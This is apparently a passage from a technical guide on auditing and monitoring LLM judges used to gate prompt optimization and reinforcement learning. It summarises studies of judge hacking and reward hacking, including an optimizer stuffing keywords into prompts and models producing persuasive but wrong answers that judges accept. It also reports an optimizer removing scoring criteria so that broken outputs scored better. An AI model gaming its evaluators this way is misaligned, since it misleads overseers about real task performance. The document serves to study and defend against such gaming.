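The task reward may also have contributed to the results. The paper's main text describes the judge as a replacement for the reward at the gate, but an appendix places it after GEPA's own check on the training examples. In the appendix's diagram, a child goes on to full validation only if its score on those examples improved and the judge accepted it. If the experiments ran this way, the judge only filtered children that had already passed the reward check. The reported scores also come from the version with the best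 validation result, so even the "fully reward-free" variants needed labelled examples to choose the final prompt.

Liu and colleagues called the judge once per example at temperature 0. They don't report any control for length or for the order of the two outputs, such as swapping or shuffling them. Position bias could therefore have made the gate favour the parent or the child.

Length bias is a particular concern for Adaptive Focus because its broadest set of criteria includes completeness, clarity and formatting, and the runs tended to move towards that set. One winning HotpotQA prompt required the agent to work through nine labelled steps and put key terms in bold. The test scores measure task performance, so padding alone couldn't have raised them, but a judge biased towards length could still have accepted changes that only made answers longer.

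The code experiments compared Direct with a judge that scored each candidate separately. Direct won eight of ten comparisons, tied one and lost one, although the separate scores also chose the parents. Against the full task reward, Direct won four comparisons and lost six. When the full reward chose the parents and the judge only accepted or rejected changes, Direct's record improved to six wins, one tie and three losses. A judge may therefore be more useful alongside a task check than in place of one.

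### Recording scores without letting them decide

A developer can test a judge before letting it accept or reject changes. *Competence, Not Accuracy* describes a "non-intervening probe", in which the judge scores answers during a normal optimization run while an automatic check makes every decision. If the judge made those decisions, its preferences would affect which versions the agent produced next, and the developer would be testing it on answers it had helped to select.

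The audit has six steps:

1. Run the optimizer on tasks with gold labels, and let the task check accept or reject each change.
2. Have the judge score every answer without seeing the gold label, and save the score with the answer, the question and the label.
3. Show the judge the content of each answer. An early version of the probe showed only the letter of a multiple-choice option, which made the judge look no better than chance.
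4. For each question with both right and wrong answers, compare every right answer with every wrong one. Count 1 if the right answer scores higher, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise.
5. Divide the total by the number of comparisons. The result is the within-question AUC.
6. Calculate a 95% interval by resampling whole questions, as in the earlier section on intervals.

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Within-question AUC compares only answers to the same question, so it is the judge's sign accuracy on pairs of one right and one wrong answer. It is 0.5 for a judge that guesses and 1 for one that always ranks the right answer higher.

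Pairing answers to different questions can make a useless judge look good. Suppose an agent answers an easy question correctly nine times out of ten and a hard one correctly once out of ten. A judge that never reads the answers scores them all 8 on the easy question and 4 on the hard one. Over all pairs of a right and a wrong answer, its AUC is 0.90, because most right answers belong to the easy question and most wrong ones to the hard question. Within each question, the AUC is 0.50 because every comparison is a tie.

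A good within-question AUC doesn't guarantee a reliable gate, because the two versions often both succeed or both fail on the same example. Suppose the child's success rate is higher than the parent's by δ, and the judge guesses whenever the two versions have the same result. On one example, the judge picks the child with probability

½ + (AUC − ½) × δ

With an AUC of 0.735 and a true gain of 10 percentage points, a single verdict favors the better version 52.4% of the time. A gate that takes the majority of three independent verdicts would accept this improvement 54% of the time and an equally large regression 46% of the time. Telling an improvement from a regression 95% of the time would take about 1,200 examples. Letting the judge record a tie when both outputs are equally good would reduce the number of examples needed, since it would no longer add random votes.

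The saved scores also show which changes the judge would have accepted. The developer can compare those decisions with the task check to get an early estimate of both error rates.

### How a judge's own ability limits it

*Competence, Not Accuracy* also derives a limit on AUC from how often the judge can solve the task itself. If the judge answers correctly with probability c and there are k possible answers,

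AUC = ½ + (ck − 1)/(2(k − 1))

The formula assumes that the judge works out its own answer and scores a candidate 1 if it matches that answer and 0 if it doesn't. It also assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent of the agent's and spread evenly over the wrong answers.

If a judge answers correctly 60% of the time (c = 0.6) on questions with four options (k = 4), a right answer matches the judge's own answer 60% of the time. A wrong answer matches only when the judge makes the same mistake, which happens 0.4/3 = 13% of the time. The AUC is (1 + 0.60 − 0.13)/2, or about 0.73. If the judge is right only 25% of the time, the two matching rates are equal and the AUC is 0.5, so a judge must be right more than 1/k of the time to be useful as a gate. With free-text answers, where two wrong answers rarely match, the formula becomes (1 + c)/2, or 0.80 for the same judge.

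The result is best read as an upper limit, because random noise in the scores moves the AUC towards 0.5, and judges and agents with similar training may make the same mistakes. If the judge in the example matched wrong answers 30% of the time instead of 13%, its AUC would fall to 0.65.

The limit doesn't apply when checking an answer is easier than finding one, for example when the judge has a detailed rubric or outside evidence. It also doesn't apply to open-ended tasks such as planning a trip, because they have no single correct answer and no fixed k. For these tasks, a developer can instead measure the judge's sign accuracy against expert labels.

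The table shows the paper's results for Claude Sonnet as the judge of answers by Claude Haiku.

| Task | k | Judge's own accuracy | Predicted limit | AUC over all pairs | Within-question AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics | 5 | 26.7% | 0.542 | 0.457 | 0.489 |
| Factual questions | no limit | 56.7% | 0.783 | 0.855 | 0.735 |
| Graduate science | 4 | 62.6% | 0.751 | 0.735 | – |

On factual questions, the AUC over all pairs exceeds the predicted limit, but the within-question AUC doesn't. In mathematics, where the judge solved problems only slightly more often than it would have by guessing, it couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. One other result, Haiku's AUC as a judge of graduate science, exceeded the limit, at 0.794 against a predicted 0.694. The study had only one answer per question there, so there is no within-question AUC.

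The result also depends on how the developer measures c. Sonnet's accuracy was 84.0% on the graduate science questions it finished, 62.6% when unfinished answers were counted as wrong, and 54.7% on a newer benchmark in the same subjects. Using 84.0% instead of 54.7% would raise the predicted limit from 0.70 to 0.89.

### What happened when the judge took control

*Competence, Not Accuracy* then let judges decide which changes to the agent to accept, and compared them with a task check and with random decisions. A judge passed the audit if the interval for its within-question AUC lay above 0.5.

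| Task | Gate | Within-question AUC | False acceptances | False rejections | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Task check | – | 0% | 0% | 0.908 |
| Factual | Judge that passed | 0.735 | 0% | 44% | 0.825 |
| Factual | Judge that failed | 0.620 | 33% | 33% | 0.842 |
| Factual | Random | – | 33% | 50% | 0.875 |
| Mathematics | Task check | – | 0% | 0% | 0.363 |
| Mathematics | Judge that failed | 0.425 | 50% | 50% | 0.238 |
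| Mathematics | Random | – | 25% | 25% | 0.350 |

The judge that passed the audit accepted no harmful changes, while both judges that failed accepted some. But the passing judge also rejected many useful changes, so its agent had the lowest final score on factual questions, below even the agent with the random gate. The differences may be due to chance, since each figure averages only two or three runs.

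A rate of 0% from such a small test is also weak evidence of safety, because a judge that rejects 20 out of 20 harmful changes could still have a true false-acceptance rate as high as 14%. The random gate's good results are a reason to include one in any audit. If random decisions work as well as the judge's, the improvement comes from the proposed changes and not from the gate.

### Choosing comparisons efficiently

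A simple gate compares each new version only with the current one and discards the loser. Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, instead keep a pool of prompts and choose which two to compare next. Their method, Double Thompson Sampling, repeats four steps:

1. Find the prompts that could still beat the most others, given the wins so far and the uncertainty about them.
2. For each of these prompts, draw random win rates that fit its record, and choose the prompt that beats the most others in the draw.
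3. Choose an opponent that it hasn't clearly beaten, again using random draws.
4. Have the judge compare the two prompts' outputs on a batch of inputs, in random order, and update the records.

The main reasoning experiments started with 20 prompts and made 750 comparisons, or about four per pair if spread evenly. Random draws concentrated the comparisons on strong prompts whose ranking was still uncertain. After rounds 10 and 20 of 30, the program replaced the ten weakest prompts with variations on the best three. Because a prompt has to keep winning, a lucky early win does less damage here than at a simple accept-or-reject gate.

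Among methods that used no labels, the optimizer had the highest accuracy on 13 of 16 reasoning tasks. One of the other methods, SPO, is an ordinary gate that accepts a new prompt if it wins a majority of three votes. On a logic task called Web of Lies, the optimizer reached 94.2%, compared with 81.8% for SPO. On a geometry task, SPO reached 65.0% and the optimizer 59.8%.

The judge's sign accuracy explains much of this pattern. When two prompts gave different answers, the Llama 3.3 judge chose the correct answer 85% of the time on Web of Lies but only 59% on geometry. On geometry, the prompt that the optimizer ranked first was typically the sixth to eighth best of 20. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, accuracy on geometry rose to 87%, and the optimizer found better prompts than SPO. Choosing comparisons well makes good use of a limited number of judge calls, but it can't compensate for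 a judge whose accuracy is close to chance.

When both prompts gave the same answer, the judge decided on the quality of their reasoning, which was a less reliable guide. Wu and colleagues therefore tried giving the winner 0.7 of a win and the loser 0.3, instead of a full win to the winner, and progress was often steadier. A developer could do the same with verdicts that an audit shows to be unreliable, such as those on pairs that differ greatly in length.

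### Improving the judge before using it

When gold labels exist for similar tasks, a developer can use them to improve the judge. *JET* (Teng, Cai and An, 2026) treats the judge as a program that extracts evidence from an agent's attempt, calls a language model and adjusts the score. A coding model rewrites this program over 20 rounds to reduce its average error on labelled attempts. The developer then freezes the judge and uses it to accept or reject changes to the agent on new tasks without labels.

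In the main test, the judge learned from an agent shopping for clothes and then guided changes to agents shopping for garden, beauty, electronics and grocery products. Starting from a basic agent, five runs with the learned judge reached an average true reward of 0.780, compared with 0.697 for five runs with a fixed scoring rubric. On shopping tasks not used in the search, the rewards were 0.792 and 0.701.

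The size of the advantage is uncertain. Five more runs with an evolved judge, using the same tasks and search settings, reached only 0.698, about the same as the fixed rubric in the main test. In that series, a judge with only an evolved prompt reached 0.551, which suggests that rewriting the judge's code helped.

Recalibrating a judge can make its scores easier to interpret without changing which version of the agent it chooses. Teng and colleagues used the labelled clothing tasks to map the fixed judge's scores to more realistic values while keeping their order. This reduced its average error on other clothing tasks from 0.158 to 0.149. But when the original and recalibrated judges chose among the same saved agents, their choices had the same average true reward.

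Choosing a better final agent also explains little of JET's advantage. Picking the best agent from each fixed-rubric run would have raised the reward only from 0.697 to 0.705. Most of the advantage came from the search producing better agents. The judge influenced the search through its earlier decisions and its written comments on what had gone wrong, so an audit should also check whether those comments identify real faults.

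In a separate set of runs, the evolved judge gave attempts that had failed completely an average score of 0.30 to 0.40, compared with 0.15 from the fixed judge. Only 15 to 22 attempts in each set of 500 failed completely, so overrating them barely affected the judge's average error. But when a judge decides whether to accept a change, overrating failures makes it more likely to accept one that sometimes breaks the agent entirely. The method also assumes that the new tasks have the same scoring rule as the labelled ones, as they did in these experiments.

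### A sample audit table

A developer can fill in the table below from one run in which the judge scores changes but doesn't decide whether to accept them. The warning signs are starting points and should be stricter when mistakes are more serious. For the unchanged-agent test, the developer runs the current agent twice on the same examples and submits the second set of outputs as if they came from a new version, to see how readily the judge accepts a change that does nothing. The final comparison needs another short run in which the judge does decide.

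| Check | What to record | Warning sign | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes | Number of gains, regressions and changes with no effect, by gold label | Fewer than 20 regressions | |
| False acceptances | Regressions accepted / all regressions | Close to the rate for a random gate | |
| False rejections | Gains rejected / all gains | So high that the agent would stop improving | |
| Harm among accepted changes | Regressions accepted / all changes accepted | Above the share the developer can tolerate | |
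| Broken tasks | Solved tasks that accepted changes break / all solved tasks | Any loss on an essential task | |
| Within-question AUC | Value and 95% interval, resampled by question | Interval includes 0.5 | |
| Judge's own ability | Accuracy c, with unfinished answers counted as wrong, and 1/k | c close to or below 1/k | |
| Order | Same candidate twice, first slot twice, second slot twice | Clear lean towards the parent's or child's usual slot | |
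| Length | How often the judge picks the longer output, minus how often it is better | Clearly different from zero | |
| Unchanged agent | Share of no-change submissions accepted | Far from 50% for a majority of forced choices | |
| Complete failures | Average score of outputs known to have failed | Close to the score of partly successful outputs | |
| Votes per decision | Smallest winning record that the gate accepts | A coin would do as well more than 5% of the time | |
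| Final comparison | Gold score of the final agent under the judge, a random gate and no changes | Judge no better than the random gate | |

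## Checking the judge again while the agent learns

Sign accuracy measured before training describes the judge's verdicts on the starting agent's outputs. Training changes those outputs, so the figure can go out of date even if the judge stays the same.

### Why the first measurement doesn't last

Suppose a judge accepts 5% of an agent's careless errors and 80% of its plausible ones. If 90% of the agent's wrong answers are careless, the judge accepts 12.5% of all wrong answers. Training makes accepted answers more likely, so plausible errors become a larger share of the wrong answers. Once they make up 90%, the same judge accepts 72.5% of all wrong answers.

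According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a reward model fitted to the starting model's outputs generally becomes a worse fit as those outputs shift, even with unlimited data. Collecting more labels at the start therefore doesn't solve this problem.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as the sum of true reward, bias and noise. Judge hacking occurs when training raises the bias term while the true reward stalls or falls. The bias depends on the output, so it can grow even if the judge doesn't change. For example, if a judge adds a tenth of a point per hundred words, the bonus grows as the agent's outputs get longer.

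The true gains also shrink as the agent's attempts become more alike, so the judge's errors give the advantage the wrong sign more often, even if they stay the same size.

A flaw in the judge affects training only if the agent produces outputs that trigger it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) multiplied how often a small maths model produced each kind of worthless answer by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the model first exploited the flaw with the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that flaw in only 6 of them.

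Exploitation appeared only on hard problems, where a wrongly accepted answer is often the only one in its group to earn a reward and so gets a large advantage. The researchers had taught the model to give worthless answers occasionally, and models without this preparation showed no exploitation within 300 steps. In some runs, the model later exploited a second flaw more than the first, so an audit before training can't cover the whole run.

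### Frozen judges on school maths

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used GRPO to train two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school maths problems. The reward was an LLM judge's estimate of whether the final answer was correct. The judge saw the problem and the model's solution but not the correct answer, and stayed frozen throughout. Wang tested eight judges in 12 combinations of judge and model, with two to four runs of each.

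The table orders the combinations by the judge's AUC before training. Approval and accuracy are measured on 200 held-out problems, before training and at step 150. The last column gives the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted, first for the starting model and then for steps 101–150.

| Judge | Model | Initial AUC | Approval | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
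| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 16% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% | 22% → 54% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 27% → 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 28% → 76% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | 27% → 89% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% | 36% → 78% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% | 45% → 91% |
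| OLMo 2 1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 43% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 45% → 99% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | – | 61% → 47% | 55% → 99% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 65% → 93% | 61% → 44% | 54% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% | 56% → 98% |

During training, the 3B Qwen judge went from approving 57% of the smaller model's answers to approving 91%, while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. By the end, at most 25 of every 91 answers the judge approved were correct.

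To test whether the judges' rewards had prevented improvement, Wang repeated the training with rewards based on the correct answers. The larger model gained 5.4 points on 500 held-out problems (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its earlier failure to improve was due to the judges' rewards. The smaller model showed no detectable gain (2.2 points, interval −1.5 to 5.9), so the judges' rewards don't explain its lack of progress. But it still scored 32% on the original 200 problems after this training, so the steep falls under the weaker judges were probably due to those judges' errors.

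Accuracy on the training attempts was misleading. It rose early in 11 of the 12 combinations, for example from 24% to 39% for the smaller model under the 3B Qwen judge. In the four cases that Wang checked, the rise came mostly from the model's random samples moving closer to the answers that were already most likely, and accuracy barely changed when the model gave its most likely answer. A developer should therefore measure true gain on held-out tasks, with the sampling settings the agent will use in practice.

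Wang measured how deeply training fooled each judge by dividing the rise in the share of wrong answers it accepted by the largest rise possible. This depth tended to be lower for judges with a higher initial AUC (correlation −0.69, interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each model family, the larger judge was fooled less, but size was a poor guide across families. With the 0.5B model, the depth was 0.37 for the 7B Qwen judge, 0.67 for the 8B Llama judge and 0.85 for the 7B OLMo judge.

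Two comparisons that Wang planned in advance went against another possible explanation, that a larger gap in ability between judge and agent gives more protection. In one, the combination with the larger gap reached a depth of 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner. But 12 combinations are too few to separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's AUC.

A length check would have missed this kind of hacking, because the wrong answers that fooled the 3B Qwen judge were shorter on average (124 tokens) than the wrong answers that didn't (146 tokens). Most of the answers that fooled it were fluent solutions with a wrong plan or an arithmetic error.

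The experiment covers one task, one judge prompt and small models. The judges answered yes or no without reasoning, and training did not penalize the agent for moving away from its starting point. The 12 combinations share judges and models, so the interval for the correlation is too narrow.

A stronger judge can stay reliable for longer. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a 1.7B model on harder maths using a 26B judge calibrated on 1,024 labelled answers. After 100 steps, the model's accuracy had risen from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as the 76.9% from training on the answer key. The judge's average error stayed stable during training. On problems that the model mostly failed, however, the judge gave answers an average 28% probability of being correct, when only 17% were. The researchers' company built the judge, and 100 steps is a short run.

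### Rising approval, falling quality

On open-ended tasks, quality often improves before it declines. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini marking its answers against checklists. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the model on a separate benchmark. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the score from Claude fell by about 22 points from its peak.

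The size of the gap between two judges' scores proves little, because one judge may be stricter. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant difference can't make one score rise while the other falls. A change in the stronger judge's errors could do so, so they also checked which criteria the weaker judge wrongly marked as met. Dropping a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step reduced the decline but didn't prevent it.

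Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of the agent's new credit was undeserved. Every 25 steps, they asked three frontier models to check the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. The score GPT-4o-mini gave the agent was highest at or near the last checkpoint, so it gave no reason to stop training earlier.

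A separate judge also needs different instructions from the training judge. In the medical run with the stronger training judge, the three frontier models preferred the trained agent on 85.8% of prompts when they used the checklists, but preferred the untrained agent on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without the checklists. The checklists mostly rewarded answers for including things, and the trained agent's answers had become longer, with more false claims.

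### Judges that reason before scoring

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge that reasons before scoring is harder to hack. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge and used its scores to fine-tune smaller Qwen3 judges. Some learned to give only a score, while others also learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. The researchers then trained three models against these judges with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps.

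With direct-scoring judges, most models eventually earned the maximum training score of 9, but their gold scores rose and then fell. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but they didn't prevent reward hacking. With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, gold scores kept rising.

Agreement with the gold judge before training didn't predict this difference. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 4B and 8B reasoning judges scored 85.9 and 89.3. A 14B direct-scoring judge that used criteria written by the gold judge scored higher, at 89.7, but training against it still led to reward hacking.

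An 8B judge that reasoned for about 43 tokens allowed more hacking than one that reasoned for about 200, and one that reasoned for nearly 1,000 gave the best results. Reasoning judges that hadn't imitated the gold judge's reasoning failed in much the same way as the direct-scoring judges.

But when Liu and colleagues read the outputs of a Llama model trained against the 4B reasoning judge, they found that some of the gains under the gold judge came from persuading judges rather than doing the tasks better. The gold judge still gave these outputs high scores after they tried several changes to its prompt. The same model scored about 90% in creative writing on a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 is the judge. Expert checks are therefore still necessary even when a stronger judge confirms a gain.

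### When a loop follows a faulty score

Self-improving loops that only rewrite prompts have similar problems. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes failures from several months of running such loops in production on contract analysis, compliance review and code quality.

In one case, a judge compared an agent's explanations with those of human reviewers and weighted certain keywords heavily. The optimizer rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed passage full of those keywords. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent got no better at finding defects.

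Other failures came from the labels and code around the judge. A data-processing bug marked a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the omission, the judge counted the report as an error, and the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. In another case, the optimizer removed a judge's scoring criteria. The evaluation program could then no longer read the judge's replies and silently gave everything a 3. Because 3 was close to the typical human score, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the optimizer selected the broken prompt.

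Rewriting a judge's rubric didn't make the judge more accurate. Wahi revised the rubric of a code-quality judge over several rounds, tightening the definitions, capping scores for known defects and adding verification steps. The judge's exact agreement with the reference scores fell from 46.3% to 42.6%. Asking for the reasons before the score, with the rubric unchanged, then raised agreement to 51.9%.

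That improvement is uncertain because the three figures correspond to 25, 23 and 28 exact matches out of 54 code repositories, each from a single run. A model had also produced the reference scores for 39 of those repositories. Most of the other test suites had fewer than 20 test cases, and every system used the same model family. The examples show ways these loops can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

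### A monitoring procedure

1. **Write the plan before training.** Choose the held-out tasks, the source of gold labels, the tie rule, the interval between checks and the stopping rule. Record the starting agent's results as a baseline.
2. **Collect fresh pairs at each check.** Run the current agent on the held-out tasks and draw the same kind of pairs as for the swap test, at random and without looking at the judge's scores. The people who label the pairs shouldn't see the judge's verdicts.
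3. **Break sign accuracy down.** Report it separately for pairs where the longer candidate is better and pairs where the shorter one is, and for large and small true gains.
4. **Compare the current agent with the starting agent.** Have both the training judge and the gold source choose between their outputs on the same tasks. If approval keeps rising while true gain stalls or falls, suspect judge hacking.
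5. **Keep a separate judge for evaluation.** Use a different model family and different instructions, and never use its verdicts for training or to choose changes. Have experts check a sample, including outputs that both judges liked.
6. **Apply the stopping rule as written.** If it fires, return to the last checkpoint with a confirmed true gain.

Step 4 is essential when the reward comes from paired comparisons within a group. The average reward in such a group is constant by design, so the training log can't show a rise in the judge's approval, but comparisons against a fixed opponent can.

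The first check should come early. In Wang's experiment, the average time to reach a depth of 0.3 ranged from 13 to 49 steps, so a first check at step 100 would have come too late for every combination. Larger models and other training settings may take longer to reach that depth. The separate judge can run every 10 or 20 steps. Experts can label less often, with an extra round whenever the two judges' scores diverge.

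Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If each of 20 independent checks has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance of at least one. Stopping only after two alarms in a row reduces the chance of stopping by mistake to about 5%, but delays a necessary stop by one check.

In a prompt-optimization loop, Wahi warns when the pass rate rises on the training cases but not on held-out ones. Most of the held-out sets had only four to eight cases, so one case could move the pass rate by 12 to 25 percentage points. Wahi also recommends planting a case that no honest agent can pass. A perfect score then suggests a leak, such as an agent reading stored answers.

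### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose a developer trains a travel-planning agent with GRPO and runs checks at the start, at step 100 and at step 200. At each check, experts label one pair of attempts from each of 200 held-out tasks, with no ties. The experts also compare the current agent's itineraries with the starting agent's. The figures in the table are invented.

| Measure | Start | Step 100 | Step 200 |
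|---|---|---|---|
| Sign accuracy, all pairs | 147 of 200 (74%) | 136 of 200 (68%) | 108 of 200 (54%) |
| Longer attempt better | 88 of 110 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 60 of 70 (86%) |
| Shorter attempt better | 59 of 90 (66%) | 56 of 100 (56%) | 48 of 130 (37%) |
| Large true gain | 84 of 100 (84%) | 57 of 70 (81%) | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Small true gain | 63 of 100 (63%) | 79 of 130 (61%) | 82 of 160 (51%) |
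| Training judge prefers current agent to starting agent | – | 64% | 78% |
| Separate judge prefers current agent | – | 60% | 57% |
| Experts prefer current agent | – | 58% | 51% |
| Average itinerary length | 420 tokens | 510 tokens | 760 tokens |

Under the developer's written rule, training stops if the training judge's preference for the current agent rises at two checks in a row while the experts' preference doesn't. It also stops if the 95% interval for sign accuracy lies entirely below 50% in any length or gain class with at least 50 pairs.

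At step 100, training continues. The experts prefer the new agent on 58% of tasks (interval 51% to 65%), so it has probably improved, and the fall in overall sign accuracy could be due to chance.

At step 200, the second condition is met. When the shorter itinerary is better, the judge is right on only 37% of pairs (interval 29% to 46%). The training judge prefers the current agent to the starting one on 78% of tasks, but the experts prefer it on only 51%. The judge has become slightly more accurate when the longer itinerary is better, as a length bias would produce.

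The rows for large and small gains help separate the two causes of decline. If the judge had kept its starting accuracy in each class, the larger share of pairs with small gains at step 200 would have lowered its overall accuracy from 73.5% to 67.2% (0.2 × 84 + 0.8 × 63). Its actual accuracy is 54%, so about 6 points of the fall come from the larger share of small gains and the other 13 from lower accuracy within the classes.

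The developer returns to the step-100 agent and confirms its gain on new tasks, since the best of several checkpoints may have scored highest partly by luck. The developer should then test a replacement judge on the pairs from step 200, where the old one failed, and check it for other biases in case the correction introduced new ones.

If the developer trains the judge, those newly labelled pairs can become training data, with others held back for testing. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, describes WebRL, a system that trains its reward model on the agent's own recent attempts. This makes the judge's training data more like the agent's outputs, but the survey lists keeping judges robust under sustained training as an open problem. The restarted run therefore needs the same checks, with a new baseline for the new judge.
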